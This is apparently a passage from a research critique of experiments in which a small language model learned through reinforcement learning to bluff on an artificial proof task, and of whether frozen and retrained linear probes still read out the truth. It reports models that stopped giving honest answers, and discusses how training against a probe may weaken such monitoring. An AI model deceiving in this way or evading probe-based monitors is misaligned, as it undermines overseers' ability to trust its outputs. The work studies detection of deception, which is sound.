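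The frozen probe deteriorated even though it was not a training target, so a similar decline after training against a probe may not be caused by that training. Testing this requires a comparison run without the probe. Wehner and Fritz included such runs. The lowest AUROCs in their experiment, 0.866 for held-out probes and 0.770 for retrained ones, came from the model trained with the text classifier.

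Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the bluffing models still represent the truth. The probes show that the true answer is linearly readable, but they may be detecting how strongly the model favours each answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right in about 99% of underivable cases, so its answers probably almost always matched the truth in the data used to fit the frozen probe. A model that now always answers "derivable" may still favour that answer less strongly when it is false, and both kinds of probe could detect this difference.

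The results come from a small model on an artificial task, with activations from a single position in the prompt. On problems with longer proofs, the original probe was only 90% accurate. In the six runs where the model stopped giving honest answers, retrained probes were still 88.3% to 90.4% accurate, and the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.895 to 0.953.
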